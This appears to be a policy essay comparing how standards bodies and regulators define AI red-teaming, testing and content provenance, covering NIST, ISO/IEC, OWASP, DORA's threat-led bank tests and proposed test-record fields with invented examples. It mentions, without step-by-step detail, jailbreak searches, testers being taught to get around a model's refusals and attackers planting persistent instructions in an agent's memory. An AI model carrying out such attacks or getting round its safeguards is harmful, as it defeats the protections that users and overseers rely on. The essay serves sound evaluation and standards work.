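A mark is useful only if someone other than the provider can read it. If 20 companies each have their own watermark and detector, a newspaper that receives an anonymous video may have to try all 20. Even then, a negative result from every detector wouldn't prove that the video is real. In its guidelines, the Commission tells providers to use publicly available, industry-standard detectors. Until common standards exist, it allows them to use their own detectors for watermarks, provided these work with other providers' detectors. It isn't obvious how companies can make their detectors work together without first agreeing on a standard.

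Naming a standard also makes a duty easier to enforce. An inspector can open a file and check whether it contains the metadata that GB 45438-2025 prescribes. California's act provides no such test for "extraordinarily difficult to remove". A watermark might withstand removal by someone using a phone app but not by an engineer with a powerful computer, and the act doesn't specify which it must withstand.

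The drawback of China's approach is that its format is national, so a provider can comply fully without meeting any California or EU requirement. If ten more countries specified their own formats, a company might have to write ten more sets of metadata into every file, and a platform would have to know which to trust.

The case for naming a standard in law is stronger for metadata than for watermarks. Companies already share a published format for signed metadata, and anyone can build software to read it. Many watermarks depend on secret patterns, and requiring one by law now could leave everyone dependent on its owner. A legislature could require a common metadata format and let a regulator update the version. For watermarks, it could set a test and let companies use any method that passes. The test might require a watermark to survive five reposts on the largest platforms at least 90% of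 the time.

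## Standards bodies' attempts to fix the terms

California's act refers companies to "widely recognized industry standards", and the European Commission looks to what experts accept as good practice. Both rely heavily on the people who write standards. Several groups are now trying to standardize the terms used in AI testing, but most of their documents are drafts or guidance, and some of the definitions conflict.

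### How a zero draft becomes a standard

A formal standard usually starts as a proposal. When ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024), the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee for AI, considered a standard for describing machine-learning models, it called for a twelve-week ballot on whether to begin. Members would receive a completed form and a draft outline. If such a ballot succeeds, a working group writes the text and members vote again on it.

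NIST heard two complaints about this process. People wanted AI standards sooner, and they wanted a wider range of experts to help write them, which tends to slow things down. In March 2025, the agency announced a pilot project to write "zero drafts", thorough texts that exist before the formal process starts. It works as follows:

1. NIST proposes topics and asks the public which ones to take up.
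2. It publishes an outline or concept paper for each chosen topic.
3. After receiving comments, it publishes a full draft and revises it through further rounds.
4. It submits the result to a standards body as a proposal.

One of the drafts concerns TEVV, NIST's collective name for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST plans to send it to INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States in SC 42. It would go further only if INCITS/AI decided to propose it and SC 42 decided to take it up. After that, NIST expects to have no more influence than a typical contributor, so even a definition that everyone liked at the draft stage could change before publication.

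NIST chose two of the four topics it had proposed, according to *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a presentation by Dunietz, the head of its AI standards group. The other chosen topic was public documentation of models and datasets. NIST passed over terms for the parts of an AI system and the people responsible for them, and technical measures for synthetic content. The synthetic content topic could have produced an agreed list of terms such as "provenance data tracking", "signed metadata" and "watermarking", and ways to measure how well each technique works. That might have settled whether a watermark counts as provenance. NIST based its choice on public comments and tried to avoid overlap with existing standards projects. It may return to the other two topics if it extends the pilot.

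The project is meant to speed up standards work, but its progress has been slow. NIST released the TEVV outline on 29 July 2025, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Seeks Comments on Outline for AI Testing* (2025). When NIST updated its project page a year later, it still had only the outline on TEVV. The first zero draft to appear was on documentation, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026).

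NIST also published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) in August, with comments open until 6 October. It sets out four stages by which an organisation can build its own assessment, rather than rely on what ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) calls "one-size-fits-all tests". A hospital and a bank need different tests, but two hospitals that each design their own will find it hard to compare results.

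### "Red teaming" in the TEVV outline

NIST's *Outline* (2025) acknowledges that some common uses of "red teaming" in AI are "at odds" with other uses in AI and with the term's meaning in other fields. NIST wants the draft to avoid such inconsistencies, partly because AI test results increasingly appear in audits and reports that people outside the field have to read. It doesn't object to every double meaning. For example, "test data" usually means inputs that a model did not see in training, and few people would confuse that with testing as a form of evaluation.

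However, the outline's list of terms to define doesn't include red-teaming. It includes testing, evaluation, verification, validation, validity and reliability, and NIST would define the names of particular methods only where necessary for the main text. NIST could therefore avoid using "red teaming" inconsistently by rarely using it, but that wouldn't help a customer who finds "red-teamed" in a model card.

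NIST arranges the four main terms in a hierarchy:

- Evaluation, the broadest term, means determining whether something meets documented criteria, or how far it does, by a documented method.
- Verification is evaluation against the specification that the developer was working to.
- Validation is evaluation against the needs of a particular use.
- Testing is one method of evaluation, in which people measure defined characteristics by a strictly specified, repeatable procedure.

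Suppose a company orders a chatbot that must answer in Spanish within three seconds. A chatbot that does so passes verification, but it could still fail validation if most of the company's customers speak Catalan.

NIST's definition of testing requires a strictly specified procedure, which fits red-teaming poorly. An expert who improvises attacks, following each hint of weakness, is doing evaluation but probably not testing. Yet Executive Order 14110 called red-teaming a "structured testing effort", and NIST's ARIA pilot made it one of three "testing levels", although the red-teamers were largely free to devise their own attacks. NIST will have to loosen the definition or find another word for the red-teamers' work.

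### Appendix or core

NIST intended to describe most methods in an appendix, if at all. It explained that the methods vary widely, some are immature, and the field is changing too fast for detailed technical rules. The standard also has to work for every sector and type of AI, and for organisations with different purposes, such as choosing a supplier or checking that a product meets a standard. NIST therefore proposed a framework to help each organisation set its objectives and choose methods that suit them.

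TechNet (2025), a trade group for technology executives, welcomed the framework but asked NIST to move "adversarial evaluation" into its core. TechNet wanted a section that would define the practice, explain when and how to do it, and make it a core rather than optional step for high-risk systems. It also asked for guidance on "purple teaming", in which attackers and defenders work together so that the defenders can immediately use each finding to improve their protections.

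TechNet defines adversarial evaluation broadly, as any deliberate attempt to get problematic outputs by feeding a system the data most likely to make it fail. In the letter's main example, an autonomous system operates in a simulated environment that learns how to defeat it, with no human attacker and no prompt. This would not have counted as red-teaming in the ARIA pilot, where NIST's definition required human testers, so moving the practice into the core would not by itself settle what to call it.

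The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) made the same request in a shorter letter with eight recommendations. All eight also appear in TechNet's letter of the same day, and both letters use the unusual phrase "persona-based" red teaming, so they probably should not be counted as two independent opinions. The Chamber also asked for "model provenance", meaning where a model came from. This adds another meaning to "provenance", which is also used for the origin of a model's training data and of the content it produces.

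Hugging Face (2025), a company that hosts AI models, thought the subject was too narrow. It told NIST that AI evaluation "is not limited to TEVV" and also includes work such as exploratory testing and studies of real-world impact. NIST's hierarchy can include these because evaluation is its broadest term, but the acronym in the title lists evaluation as one of four items.

TechNet is right that an organisation could follow NIST's framework without attacking its own system, because the organisation chooses both the objectives and the methods. But requiring red-teaming would achieve little while the term is so loosely defined. NIST could define red-teaming in the main text and leave the techniques to the appendix, which would give TechNet part of what it wants without prescribing methods that may soon be out of date.

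TechNet also proposed a severity scale and a library of mathematically defined metrics, which could help people compare results. The scale would be modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws, and would help separate trivial findings from critical ones. The library would help less than TechNet suggests, at least for red-teaming. Two testers could use the same formula for attack success rate, but their results wouldn't be comparable if one allowed ten attempts and the other a hundred.

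### ISO's project on red-teaming

ISO and IEC have a project, TS 42119-7 (*Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*), that will give guidance on red-teaming all types of AI system. Its scope includes definitions, risks and attack routes, how to plan and carry out an assessment, how to report the findings, and where red-teaming fits in a system's life cycle. ISO and IEC publish a technical specification (TS) when a subject is still developing or members can't yet agree on a full international standard.

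Part 7 is to follow the processes of ISO/IEC 29119 "as appropriate". That series covers how to plan, run and document software tests in general, so a red team that followed it would produce records that any software tester could recognise. The series also includes exploratory testing, in which testers design and run tests as they go, so improvised attacks count as testing more easily under it than under NIST's outline. NIST based its stricter definition on the ISO 17000 family, which concerns checking products against requirements, so both definitions draw on ISO standards.

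| Part of ISO/IEC 42119 | Subject | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Part 2 | How to apply the 29119 series to AI | Published in November 2025 |
| Part 3 | Verification and validation | Final draft in 2026 |
| Part 7 | Red-teaming | Registered as a project in April 2025 |
| Part 8 | Quality of generative AI that turns text prompts into text | Registered as a project |

A joint group from SC 42 and SC 7 (the software and systems engineering subcommittee) is responsible for Part 7, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. In August 2026 the page still listed Part 7 as an approved work item, the status it had received 16 months earlier. ISO/IEC members voted on the final draft of Part 2 from 9 June to 4 August 2025, and it was published in November. Part 7 has to go through a similar vote, so it seems unlikely to appear for at least some months.

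Part 7 may also be weaker than buyers hope. According to its scope, it will provide only "guidance", while ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) contains both requirements and guidance. If the final version keeps that wording, a customer could ask a supplier to follow Part 7 but might have trouble showing that the supplier hadn't.

The series is inconsistent in places with NIST's outline, which is meant for the same subcommittee. The final draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), treats evaluation as one approach to verification and validation, alongside formal methods and simulation, whereas NIST treats verification and validation as types of evaluation. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* treats safety as an aspect of quality, but NIST lists quality and functional safety as separate concerns. SC 42 would have to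 reconcile these differences if it took up NIST's draft.

Part 8, which Singapore proposed, also uses red-teaming as a method and builds on Part 7. It therefore relies on a definition that isn't final, much as ISO's draft extension for PDF files relies on the unfinished version of the C2PA specification.

### Industry and government documents

OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities, has moved faster. In January 2025 it published a guide to red-teaming generative AI, which it described as a "risk-based methodology" (OWASP, 2025), and it followed the guide with a manual.

 

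OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) divides red-teaming into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. The manual was open for public comment by July 2026, according to NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to it, and OWASP released it in October.

These phases come from the security tradition. "Persistence" normally means keeping access to a system after breaking in. The term fits an AI agent with long-term memory, where an attacker could plant an instruction that survives into later sessions. It is harder to apply to a case without an attacker, such as the therapy chatbot in the Chinese interviews. OWASP nevertheless intends the method for safety and robustness as well as security, and includes remediation, which is traditionally the blue team's job.

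OWASP's emphasis on "reproducible findings" suggests a way around the problem with NIST's definition of testing. A tester may find a flaw by an improvised route that nobody could repeat exactly, but if the tester records the successful attack, others can still check that it works.

The European standard ETSI EN 304 223 also focuses on security. It sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems, so it mostly does not cover unfair answers to honest users. An "EN" number alone does not make a standard harmonised under EU law.

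The Frontier Model Forum classifies safety evaluations by method and by objective. Red-teaming is a method, like benchmarks and controlled trials. The objectives include finding the limit of a model's dangerous abilities before developers add protections, and testing how well those protections work. A red team could serve either objective. Anthropic's biosecurity experts, for instance, were mainly concerned with what the model could do.

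The Forum quotes the definition of red-teaming from Executive Order 14110 (misnumbered as 14410 in the Forum's footnote), then adds that red-teaming usually differs from capability evaluations in how closely it simulates "a particular threat actor". The order had no such condition, so the Forum quotes the broad meaning but then describes something closer to the narrow one.

NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, published its first guidance in July 2026. Its ten members include the EU, the United States, Japan and Kenya. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) covers automated evaluations, in which software grades a model's answers. It describes "safeguard or 'red-team testing'" as adversarial probing of systems to find vulnerabilities, but excludes this testing from its scope, even when testers automate it. The network may cover such testing later, but UK AISI's *International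 evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names the abilities of AI agents as the next priority.

The network departs from the Forum's classification by treating "safeguard" and "red-team" testing as the same thing. Suppose a developer feeds a model 500 fixed harmful requests and uses software to count how many it refuses. The developer could report the results under any of three names. To the network, this is automated red-team testing. In the Forum's taxonomy, it would probably be a benchmark with the objective of evaluating safeguards. In NIST's pilot, it would have been model testing, because someone had written the prompts in advance.

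| Document | What red-teaming means | What it builds on |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's TEVV outline | Not yet defined | ISO 9000 and the ISO 17000 family |
| ISO/IEC 42119-7 | An assessment of any type of AI system, with documented findings | ISO/IEC 29119 |
| OWASP's manual | Eight phases, ending with repairs | Security testing |
| Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy | A structured search for flaws, usually simulating a threat | Executive Order 14110 |
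| The network's best practice | Adversarial probing for vulnerabilities | NIST AI 800-2, a guide to automated evaluations |

The documents have more in common than their definitions suggest. The Forum and the network both separate red-teaming from routine measurement of a model's abilities, and ISO and OWASP both expect a red team to report what it found. The network did not write its advice for red-team reports, but following it would improve many of them. NAAIMES tells evaluators to give "a precise and operational definition" of what they are measuring and to keep the scoring the same in every comparison. It allows them to adapt prompts to each model if they want to know the most it can do. For red teams, this would mean using the same judge for two models while letting the attackers choose different attacks.

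It may be easier to agree on terms for attacks than on a definition of red-teaming. NIST (2025) published a taxonomy and glossary of attacks on machine learning, with terms such as "data poisoning" and "evasion", to give other standards a common language. Testers who disagree about whether their work is red-teaming could still use these terms to list the attacks they tried.

### A new name for AI

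President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that federal agencies must use the new term in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents as far as the law allows. The old term remains in existing statutes, regulations and contracts.

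The order defines superintelligence (SI) as the technologies that a federal statute already calls artificial intelligence, so it did not change what the law covers. The statute's definition includes machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set, which is broad enough to include a spam filter. In the technology industry, however, "superintelligence" typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

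A new label can cause confusion even when the definition stays the same. A count of federal reports with "artificial intelligence" in the title would fall sharply after September, even if agencies were writing about the subject as much as before. Agencies also mix the terms. Giella found that the Department of Energy had announced awards for "Super Intelligence" in science, while six of the 12 projects listed from one of its offices had "AI" in their names. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

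The Wiley alert warns that federal terminology could diverge from international standards, state laws and companies' own rules. NIST has said it is updating its communications to include the new term, "Super Intelligence". SC 42 and its published documents use "artificial intelligence", so if NIST put the new term in the title of its TEVV draft, the committees would presumably have to change it back.

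A glossary can deal with two names for the same thing in a single line. "Red-teaming" is a harder problem because it is one name for several activities, and people have to agree on what a red team does before a glossary can help.

The international network of AI institutes, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, had also changed its name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* links the new name to a "re-focus" on measurement and evaluation, so this renaming did reflect a change in the network's work, or at least in its priorities.

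The legal definition of SI may still change. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft one. No proposal seems to have become public by early December, though the adviser could have submitted one privately. Congress would then have to pass it. Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, has said that Congress will use "SI" only for a frontier language model that is close to superintelligence or has reached it. If a statute adopted that narrower meaning, many of the systems called SI in federal documents from autumn 2026 would no longer qualify.

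## What a shared definition would have to specify

EU law already specifies what a red team must do when it tests a bank or other financial firm. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, covers the computer security of banks, insurers and other financial firms. It defines "threat-led penetration testing". Penetration testing means trying to break into a computer system, with the owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. The threat-led kind "mimics the tactics, techniques and procedures of real-life threat actors" and takes place on a firm's critical "live production systems", the ones it is using to serve customers.

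The European Central Bank (ECB) published a voluntary framework for such tests, TIBER-EU, in 2018, before the law existed. The current version is the *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025). The detailed legal rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), follow the TIBER-EU method. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) explains that the law sets "what" a test must achieve, while TIBER-EU, which isn't binding, explains "how".

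### How a bank's red team works

Authorities normally require these tests from systemically important banks, for example, and from payment firms that have handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. Such firms must run a test at least every three years, unless the authority changes the interval. A test goes as follows:

1. The authority notifies the firm, which sets up a small "control team" to manage the test. The firm's defenders, the blue team, don't know that a test is coming.
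2. An outside threat intelligence provider studies who might attack the firm and proposes scenarios. The head of the control team chooses at least three, and no more than one of them may rest on a hypothetical threat.
3. The red team attacks for at least 12 weeks, trying to reach agreed targets called "flags". If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network.
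4. Within four weeks of the end of the attack, the testers report which flags they reached, which they missed and what leg-ups they received. Within ten weeks, the blue team writes its own report and replays the attack with the testers.
5. The firm sends the authority a summary and a plan for repairs, and the authority issues an attestation.

An outside red team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and at least two more testers with two years each. Banks that EU supervisors class as "significant" must always use outside testers. Other firms may use their own staff if the authority approves, but must bring in outsiders at least once every three tests. A test manager from the authority follows the whole process. The authority can refuse the attestation if, for instance, the firm breaks the test's secrecy.

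The attestation certifies that the firm ran the test properly, not that the firm is secure. It lists the dates, the business functions in scope, any of those functions that the testers didn't attack, the length of the attack in days and the documents the authority examined, but none of the findings. The ECB writes that a test does not end in a "pass or fail" and describes tests as "snapshots". The attestation must also state whether the firm used the second part of Article 5(3), but Article 5 of the published regulation has only two paragraphs. The drafters presumably meant the exception in Article 7(2), which lets a firm hire less experienced testers in exceptional circumstances.

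Many banks operate in several countries, and without an agreement each country's authority might demand its own test. Under the European Commission's rules, the home authority normally leads and informs the other authorities it thinks should be involved. Those authorities have 20 working days to ask to observe the test or assign their own test manager. Other authorities can then rely on the attestation instead of ordering another test. This means accepting only that the test followed the common rules, and they can read the summary and repair plan to judge how serious the findings are.

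### What carries over to AI

AI developers could borrow the idea of certifying how a test was run without grading the result. Feffer and colleagues cite Wood and Duggan, who wrote that red-teaming "is not an audit" and that treating it as one may lead people to share less about vulnerabilities. A bank that can't fail the test has less reason to hide that the testers reached a flag. Similarly, a developer that couldn't fail would probably have less reason to hide that its red team got a model to misbehave.

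The rules on leg-ups and missed flags would also be useful. Anthropic gave its biosecurity experts a leg-up when it taught them to get around its model's refusals, and anyone reading the results needs to know that. Listing missed flags shows how many targets the testers had in total, which many AI reports leave out. Developers could copy the secrecy too. A company that claims its staff notice and block people who misuse its chatbot could test this by sending in a red team without telling those staff.

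Other parts fit AI less well. A firm that took all the time allowed would take about 60 weeks to get from the first notification to the repair plan, but Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 within two months of each other. Developers also want to find dangerous behaviour before a model has any users, so they can't do all their testing on live systems. And the threat-led approach assumes an attacker, so it would miss problems like the therapy chatbot's confusing questionnaires.

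It is also easier to tell whether a tester has reached a payment system than whether a chatbot's dieting advice is harmful. Mutual recognition would be even harder, because every country would need an authority that applies the same rules. Two AI institutes without common rules could still use each other's results if the testers recorded enough about what they did.

### Ten fields for a test record

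Feffer and colleagues wrote their list of questions to decide what such a record should contain, and grouped the questions by whether testers should answer them before, during or after an exercise. Hoda Heidari, a member of the team, presented a shorter version at a February 2024 workshop. The resulting paper, Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024), called for a "functional definition" of red-teaming that covers its components, scope and limitations.

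*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how developers report the results of a different kind of test, benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The standard has 28 criteria, and a reviewer gives a report one point, half a point or nothing for each. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so usually only 22 or 23 apply to a single benchmark. McCaslin and colleagues warn that STREAM is not sufficient for red-teaming, but many of its criteria would apply there too.

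Together with the banking rules, these lists suggest ten fields for a record of red-teaming or field testing:

1. Object and version: exactly what the testers examined, and whether it was a model alone or a complete product.
2. Safeguards: which protections were on and which were off.
3. Environment: where the test took place, whether the system had already been released, and whether it could affect real people or outside systems.
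4. People and access: who the testers were, how the organisation chose and rewarded them, what instructions they had, and what they could see or change.
5. Aim or threat model: what the testers wanted to find out and, if they were imitating an attacker, what kind.
6. Effort: hours, attempts, computing power and any outside help.
7. Success criterion and judge: what counted as a success or failure, who or what decided, and how reliable those decisions were.
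8. Result with denominator: how many successes or failures there were, and out of how many.
9. Action taken: what the organisation changed, who was responsible, and how anyone checked that it worked.
10. Disclosure: what the organisation has withheld, why, and who outside has seen it.

Some entries should be written before testing starts, because a company that decides what result would be acceptable only after seeing the result can nearly always accept it. Feffer and colleagues therefore want testers to set a threshold of acceptable risk in advance. STREAM requires a report to state which scores would suggest that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether the developer chose them before testing. In one of its examples, a developer decides beforehand that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, on a laboratory troubleshooting test is strong evidence that the model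 lacks expert skill. A higher score means that the developer has to do more tests, but it doesn't prove that the model has expert skill.

With these fields, an operational definition can be short. An exercise is red-teaming if people or software deliberately tried to make a system fail or cause harm. It is field testing if people used the system for its ordinary purpose in realistic or real conditions and nobody told them to break it. In both cases, the record must also have all ten entries.

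### Two invented test records

Suppose a pharmacy chain has built a chatbot that answers customers' questions about their medicines. The chain first pays a red team to attack the chatbot, fixes the problems the team finds, and then tries the new version on customers. The chain and all the figures are invented.

| Field | Red-teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|
| Object and version | Complete chatbot, version 2.3 | Complete chatbot, version 2.4 |
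| Safeguards | All on, except the automatic suspension of suspicious accounts | All on |
| Environment | Private copy of the service, with 40 made-up customer files | Websites of three branches, with real customers |
| People and access | Four paid outside testers, two of them pharmacists, with ordinary customer accounts | 412 unpaid customers who agreed to take part, out of 1,030 invited, with their own accounts |
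| Aim or threat model | Find out whether a dishonest customer could read other people's prescriptions | Find out how often customers misunderstand how to take a medicine |
| Effort | 120 hours over two weeks; up to 25 conversations for each file | 655 conversations over six weeks |
| Success criterion and judge | An attack succeeds if the chatbot names a medicine in the file; an employee outside the team checks the transcript | A failure is a customer who gives the wrong dose or timing by phone the next day; a pharmacist checks the answer against the label |
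| Result with denominator | 3 of 40 files exposed, in 959 conversations | 9 of 300 customers wrong; 112 didn't answer the phone |
| Action taken | Developers added a login check; the testers repeated the three attacks on version 2.4, and all failed | Pharmacists corrected the nine customers; developers reworded the advice on "twice a day" |
| Disclosure | Wording of the successful attacks withheld; the data protection authority has it | Customers' conversations withheld for privacy |

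The chain could truthfully advertise that attackers succeeded in only 0.3% of conversations, but they also exposed 7.5% of the files they tried to open. A reader can work out both figures from the record. The record also shows that the testers could continue after behaviour that would have got a real customer's account suspended, so a real attacker might have exposed fewer files. These results are for version 2.3. Version 2.4 withstood the three known attacks, but nobody has searched it for new ones.

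In the field test, 3% of the customers who answered the phone had misunderstood. If everyone who didn't answer had misunderstood too, the rate would be 29%. That is very unlikely, but reporting only the 3% would hide the possibility that confused customers were harder to reach. The field test also lacks a human baseline or another point of comparison, which STREAM would require in a benchmark report. Some customers misunderstand a printed leaflet, and unless the chain knows how many, it can't tell whether its chatbot made things better or worse.

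### A record for provenance

Provenance needs different fields because people need to know how far to rely on a claim about a file. Suppose the same chatbot also illustrates leaflets that show customers how to use an inhaler.

| Field | Provenance record |
|---|---|
| Object and version | Leaflet pictures from version 2.4 of the chatbot |
| Claim made | The chain's AI system generated this picture at the stated time; the chain makes no claim here that the instructions are correct |
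| How the claim is bound to the content | A signed Content Credential with a hash of the file, and a watermark that leads to a stored copy of the credential |
| Who can verify it | Anyone with a C2PA validator can check the credential; only a free page on the chain's website can read the watermark |
| What it survives | The credential survives ordinary copying but not websites that strip metadata. The watermark was readable in 188 of 200 pictures after one upload to a social network, and in 131 of 200 after printing and photographing |
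| What a missing mark means | Nothing by itself, because older leaflets have no mark and editing can destroy one |
| Disclosure | The watermark's secret key withheld, because someone could use it to forge marks |

Under this definition, an organisation could call its work content provenance if it filled in every field. A company that only watermarks its pictures would qualify, and so would one that only signs them, but their records would be quite different. The definition can therefore be used without deciding whether a watermark counts as provenance, a question NIST and C2PA answer differently.

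The meaning of a missing mark depends on where someone finds the file. On social media, an inhaler picture with no mark could have come from anywhere. In the chain's printing system, every new picture should arrive with its credential intact, so a missing credential would be a good reason to stop the print run. A record might therefore need two entries on missing marks, one for files that have stayed within a controlled system and one for files that have not.

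### Three ways to share a definition

Even if everyone agreed on the fields, they would still have to decide who may use the word "red-teaming". One proposal is to adopt a narrow definition, such as imitating a particular adversary with the owner's permission. Another is to keep the broad meaning but divide it into named subtypes. A third would let people use the word as they like but require them to publish the fields.

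| Exercise | Narrow definition | Named subtypes | Free use with disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five employees casually prompt a chatbot for an afternoon | Not red-teaming | Exploratory red-teaming | Red-teaming, with an effort of one afternoon on record |
| Clinicians pose as users with eating disorders and ask for diet advice | Not red-teaming | User-harm red-teaming | Red-teaming, with no attacker in the threat model |
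| Attacker models search for jailbreaks for a week | Depends on whether they imitate a real adversary | Automated red-teaming | Red-teaming, with the computing power on record |
| Specialists imitate a known criminal group for 12 weeks | Red-teaming | Threat-led red-teaming | Red-teaming, with the group and the 12 weeks on record |

A narrow definition is the easiest to write into a contract, and it would stop a company from passing off an afternoon of testing by its employees as red-teaming. But it would also exclude testing by clinicians, which may matter more to users than another simulated theft. The clinicians could continue their work under a different name, but they might receive less funding if the law required only "red-teaming".

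A narrow definition could also tie a young practice to its early methods. Participants at the Carnegie Mellon workshop heard that early exercises had mostly tested language models, so a definition from that time might have described an attack as a series of prompts. It would have been a poor fit for later AI agents that read web pages and run code. European banks had almost seven years of voluntary tests before DORA applied, and most of the practical advice is still in a framework that the ECB can update without new legislation.

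DORA created a separate legal term for one demanding kind of test rather than restricting the term "red team" in general. It lists a dozen or so other tests under their own names, including vulnerability scans, source code reviews and ordinary penetration tests. This is closer to a family of subtypes than to a single narrow definition. Banks can do the cheaper tests more often without anyone confusing them with the 12-week attack.

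For AI, it is less obvious how to divide red-teaming into subtypes. Feffer and colleagues found three kinds of team in their case studies: chosen experts, crowds and language models. Subtypes based on who attacks would separate these, but would group a search for security flaws with a search for offensive jokes. Subtypes based on aims would separate those searches but group the different kinds of team together. OpenAI's testing of GPT-6 Astra used both attacker models and people, so it would need at least two names if subtypes were based on who attacks. Journalists and advertisers would probably shorten the names to "red-teaming" anyway. And a subtype's name doesn't show how much effort went into the testing unless the definition sets a minimum, as DORA does.

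Requiring companies to publish a record of their tests avoids most of these problems because nobody has to agree on categories beforehand. If developers invent a new kind of attack, they can describe it in the record's existing fields. The requirement should apply whenever a company uses a test to support a public claim about safety, whatever it calls the test. If the requirement covered only tests called "red-teaming", a company with an embarrassing record could avoid publishing it by saying "adversarial evaluation" instead.

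Companies might treat the record as a formality. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this in STREAM by replacing vague questions with concrete ones. For instance, they ask about the question writers' experience in the field and whether someone independently reviewed the answers, not only whether the report describes how the developer made the test. They also had five people score two reports using a late draft of STREAM, then clarified its wording. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) has since applied STREAM to three frontier model reports that predate it.

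Asking good questions about a test doesn't improve the test. McCaslin and colleagues accept that a report could satisfy STREAM even if the evaluations in it were "highly flawed", as long as readers could see the flaws. But readers can't see that an entry is false. Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests on its diesel cars, and a company willing to do that could fill in all ten fields with false entries. Important records therefore need an outside check, such as the one by the test manager who follows a bank's red team. Heidari's criteria include who can verify the reports.

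The cost to small organisations depends on whether the rule requires them to record the testing they did or to run a particular test. A three-person company can write "two employees, one afternoon" at almost no cost. If disclosure were voluntary, that company would look bad beside a rival that published nothing, which is a good reason to make disclosure mandatory for both. McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template and say that many of their criteria need only a few sentences. A rule that required 12 weeks of work by outside specialists would be far more expensive, and DORA exempts the smallest firms from its version of such a rule.

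Small companies could also share a test. In some cases, DORA allows several financial firms that depend on the same technology supplier to take part in one "pooled" test. Ten clinics that use the same AI model could do something similar, and each would then only have to test what it had added, such as its own instructions or patient records. The model's developer would have to cooperate, because the clinics can't describe safeguards they don't know about.

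Disclosing the wording of a successful jailbreak would clearly help attackers, but disclosing the number of hours or the denominator seldom would, so a company usually has no security reason to withhold those figures. STREAM lets a developer give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then provides a statement for the published report. Bank authorities can likewise ask for reports that leave out sensitive information. The main difficulty for AI is finding enough outside bodies with the skill and time to read what companies withhold.

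Disclosure seems the best general rule, since the other two proposals still need its fields to show what a team did. But it sets no minimum, so a law requiring red-teaming before a hospital or a bank uses an AI system would need more. Legislators could follow DORA and give one demanding kind of test its own name, with a minimum length, qualified testers and an authority that can refuse to certify it. "Threat-led red-teaming" would be a reasonable name where the danger is an attacker. A therapy chatbot would need a different named test, with a minimum number of users and someone qualified to judge whether the chatbot had harmed them.
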